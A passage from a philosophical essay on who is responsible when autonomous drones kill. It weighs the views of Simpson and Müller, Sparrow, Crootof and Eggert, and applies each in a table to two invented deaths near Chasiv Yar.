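Policy F saves more lives than E, but it protects everyone else by making the risk to a million people five times what it was. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G if the attacker's soldiers face no risk and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human soldiers. They therefore require that the weapons lower the risk to civilians compared with an all-human force, and that the remaining risk be as low as the technology allows.

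The first condition is too easy to meet in Ukraine, where the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a piloted drone, not a platoon of infantry. The second condition is stricter. If a piloted drone could do the job with less danger to civilians, the army should use it, although jamming may make that impossible.

Accuracy tests alone can't show that either condition is met, because the risk to civilians also depends on how often the army attacks. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half.

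### Answering for the use of an instrument

If an autonomous weapon is an instrument, the person who launches it answers for that decision, including where and when she launches it and what she did to find out how it would behave. She answers for it even if she doesn't control every later step. In the case of the farmer with the spade, if nobody could tell the commander what her drone's software had learned, she had a reason not to launch it near farms.

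This removes much of the responsibility gap. The commander usually knows that the machine is unpredictable and chooses to launch it anyway, so, contrary to Sparrow, its unpredictability does not weaken her responsibility. The gap remains for failures that nobody had reason to expect, but those can happen with any weapon.

Liu warns that punishing whoever was closest to the machine could still make that person a scapegoat. He points out that no single part of a network or swarm controls the result. Many people may each have made a small mistake. This problem doesn't depend on autonomy, though, as the many separate faults behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

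Crootof would make states strictly liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody was at fault. Simpson and Müller's argument is compatible with this. They think a company that sells a valuable malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients the drug harms, even if selling it was right. They also suggest that the law might demand perfect reliability where morality doesn't, because this would encourage states to make safer weapons.

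Sparrow thinks the families are owed an explanation of who decided and why, which money wouldn't give them. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) thinks the hardest cases are those in which a machine reduces total harm but makes the remaining wrongs harder to put right. A state could reduce this conflict by naming a responsible officer before each launch and publishing an investigation after any wrongful death.

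### Does delegation change who may be killed?

Eggert also asks whether the same moral rules apply to machines and people. A person's right not to be killed normally corresponds to someone else's duty not to kill them. A machine can kill without having any duties, so it is unclear whether it violates its victim's rights or whether the victim is merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning.

Eggert rejects the comparison with lightning. She also considers the philosopher Judith Thomson's view that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, but critics object that a falling boulder would then violate people's rights too. A third option is to program the machine to behave as if it had duties, but it still wouldn't understand them or care about getting the decision right. Eggert acknowledges a more immediate answer, that the people who designed or activated the machine had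 the duty. That answer covers the civilian near Chasiv Yar, so Eggert's puzzle remains only for a machine so independent that nobody can trace the killing to a person's breach of duty.

She also argues that the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers, because a terrified soldier who kills an innocent person may have an excuse and a machine never does. But an excuse only reduces the soldier's blame. The killing was still wrong, so the same rule could apply to both.

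Self-defence supports her conclusion better. A soldier at a checkpoint may be justified in shooting at someone who runs towards him in the dark, because he could be killed if he waits. If a robot guards the checkpoint instead, only the machine is at risk, so it can wait until it is clear whether the person is armed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin counts the ability to risk damage among the advantages of machines. If the robot is not protecting anyone, using it as the guard reduces the number of people it is permissible to shoot.

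Eggert also raises the opposite possibility, that delegating a harmful act to a machine might make an ordinarily impermissible act permissible. A drone much more accurate than artillery could make an attack permissible, but because of its accuracy rather than the delegation. Shelling a mortar position beside a school might cause excessive harm to civilians, while a drone that hit only the mortar might not, and a pilot who could hit the mortar just as precisely would have the same permission. A commander certainly can't escape the rule against killing prisoners by sending a machine that has no duties, because she breaks the rule herself when she sends it.

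### The civilian and the surrendering soldier

The table applies each account to the two invented deaths near Chasiv Yar, assuming that the drones worked as the published story describes.

| Account | Who answers for the civilian? | Who answers for the surrendering soldier? |
|---|---|---|
| **The drone as a weapon** | The people who planned the attack, if they knew or recklessly ignored that civilians might be there | The same people, if they knew or recklessly ignored that the drones would attack soldiers who gave up |
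| **The drone as a combatant** | The commander, only if she had reason to expect the killing and didn't prevent it | The same |
| **The drone as a child soldier** | Whoever sent it, if the law banned its use | The same |
| **The drone as an animal** | Unclear, perhaps its handler | The same |
| **Sparrow in 2007** | The commander, as with artillery | The commander; perhaps nobody, if the machine had understood the surrender and attacked anyway |
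| **Simpson and Müller** | Any official, engineer or commander who failed to set, meet or respect a proper standard; otherwise nobody is to blame | The same |
| **The drone as an instrument** | Whoever launched it, with blame depending on what they knew or should have found out | The same |
| **Strict state liability** | Ukraine, regardless of fault | The same |

Most of the accounts hold the people who sent drones this simple responsible for what the drones do. The planners' guilt for the civilian's death would depend mainly on how carefully they had checked the area. They could hardly call the death an accident if they knew that people still lived there, but they would have a much better defence if they had watched the area for days and seen only soldiers.

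The planners could easily have foreseen that a soldier might surrender, since Ukraine was already telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to drones. Watching the area beforehand couldn't have ruled this out, because a soldier may give up only when he sees the drone. The law also forbids conducting an attack on the basis that there will be no survivors, and setting drones to attack whatever they find comes close to that. The drones differ from artillery, to which the planners could compare them, because their software would have examined this man and attacked him for looking like a person.

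On Simpson and Müller's account, the government would probably deserve blame too. They want states to license these weapons only after thorough testing and inspection, and this was reportedly a trial. Trying out software on whoever happens to be in an area puts use before testing, unless the developers had already tested it thoroughly somewhere safe.

Under strict liability, the civilian's family would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. They would still have to prove that a Ukrainian drone had killed him, which would be very hard without video of the attack. Requiring armies to keep records of every autonomous attack and disclose them to investigators would help the family more than a new legal category for the drone.
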